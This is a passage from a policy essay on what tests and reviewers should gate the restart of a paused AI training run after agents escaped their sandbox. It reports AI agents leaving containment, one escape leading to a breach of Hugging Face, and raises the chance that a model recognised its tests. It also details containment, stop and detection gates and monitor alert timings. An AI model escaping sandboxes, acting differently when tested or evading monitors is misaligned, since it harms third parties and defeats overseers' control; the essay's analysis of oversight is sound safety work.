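- Which further safeguards did the developer reject, and why would each have cost grossly more than it was worth?
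- Does anyone know of a danger that the gates do not measure, including signs that the model recognised the tests?

The second question must also cover other uses of the model. OpenAI's guidelines say that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, such as to train or score other models. Otherwise, a developer could abandon the model that escaped but still train the replacement on its output.

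The head of the training run signs the answers and accepts the remaining risk in their own name. The head of safety, the head of security and the chief scientist can each veto the restart, with written reasons. An outside assessor, whom the developer chose before the incident, inspects the raw records and certifies that the tests took place as described. The run stays paused without this certificate. The assessor does not decide whether the risk is acceptable.

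During a pause, the developer may tighten the gates but not loosen them. It must also report every series of tests, including those its safeguards failed.

Permission lapses after 100,000 episodes or six weeks, or sooner if a checkpoint solves a hacking task that the tested model could not. Because researchers change the settings so often, they must repeat only the containment and single-mistake tests after a change, and only on the altered part.

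The tests don't have to take long. With 500 agents, the containment attack lasts ten hours, and the drills take about 30 hours if engineers run them one after another. Repairs will probably take longer, because each new hole resets the containment clock, as yesterday's hole would in the invented case.

Five thousand agent-hours of red-team search is generous for the period it covers. At the invented rate of one unsafe attempt per 1,000 episodes, the model would make 100 attempts in 100,000 episodes. If each attempt lasted an hour, the red team would have searched 50 times as long as the model. The comparison would not hold if the model became much more persistent during training, which is one reason for the early expiry.

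### The illustration and September 2026

If OpenAI had applied this standard to the work it restarted in August, two gates would probably have kept the affected environment closed. A single configuration error allowed the September escape, so the environment seems to have lacked the protection that the single-mistake gate requires. The environment might also have failed the stop gate, since the stop in September took about five times the illustrative limit. A drill would have revealed the delay unless its cause affected only that run. The detection gate would not have kept the environment closed, because the alert came in time.

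The test is easier to pass than it looks, since anyone who writes a standard after an incident can make sure it would have stopped that incident. The agents' earlier escape, which led to the July breach of Hugging Face, is a harder test. OpenAI replayed the records of that breach with its expanded monitoring switched on. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

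That alert would count as a miss under the illustration's 15-minute limit. But even if staff had then taken two and a half hours to stop the agents, they would have stopped them more than 27 hours before the break-in. The gate would therefore have penalised a monitor that could well have prevented the most serious incident of the year. A limit of several hours would have been enough in July but would be too long for an agent that could reach passwords, so a developer would have to set a separate limit for each environment.

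The illustration might have delayed the restart of 1 October, but OpenAI has not published the records needed to tell, such as the hours of attack since the last repair and the results of any drills. Each of the red-team escapes that The Tribune reports would have reset the containment clock. On the public evidence, then, the run would have stayed paused. OpenAI may have had enough private evidence to pass every gate within the 11 days, and an assessor with access to that evidence could have confirmed whether it did.

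The example standard would not have prevented the July breach, because it applies only after a containment failure. A developer could require the same tests before the first run in any new environment. This would require more testing, but the developer would learn about the faulty shutdown in a drill.

### Who would check

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said in an interview quoted in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for this but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company that makes the right decision in September may make a different one when it needs money. The argument is stronger for restarts, because customers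 can at least examine a released model, but nobody outside the company can see a training run resume.

The pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found faults in OpenAI's internal safeguards, but it had no part in deciding when work could resume. According to The Straits Times, training had been running again for three weeks when the two groups published their findings, and they had not yet verified the repairs.

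Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September, when both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI has since arranged for METR to examine its largest reinforcement-learning run. Embedded evaluators are well placed to check a restart because they already know the systems when something goes wrong. An outsider who arrived on the first day of an 11-day pause might spend most of it getting access to the records.

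Embedded evaluators work inside a company at its invitation, so they may hesitate to publish a finding that could end the arrangement. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, by contrast, the regulator paid the on-site inspector. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have given its evaluators a veto over restarts. A contract could give them one, for example by requiring an evaluator's signature on the test results.

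The companies are also planning a shared body, which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a design based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. The new body would test AI models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. AI laboratories would fund it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board.

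OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of that month, the planned body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Hassabis had wanted it operating before the end of the year.

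In his design, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. This process would not cover a paused training run. The body could still influence restarts by publishing a common test for sandboxes and shutdowns, which would make results from different companies comparable. To approve restarts itself, it would have to work faster. A 30-day review that began after OpenAI's repairs would have extended its pause from 11 days to about 41, and a developer that expected such a delay would be more reluctant to pause.

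TechCentral reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency could delay a restart if Congress extended its power to training. OpenAI's November proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits and what part governments would play.

Any of these reviewers would need a consistent way to grade danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes a common hazard scale. OpenAI rated the misses in its summer replay as low-severity, and a shared scale would let an outsider check such a rating against the definitions other companies use. A scale cannot delay anything unless a law or contract attaches consequences to its levels. Nuclear regulators have graded accidents from one to seven for decades, but the grade does not determine when a reactor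 may restart.

A court could delay a restart. If a judge granted the order that Florida's attorney general has requested, and it covered training, OpenAI would have to satisfy a third party before resuming work. The judge would first have to decide who that third party should be and what it should ask OpenAI to prove.
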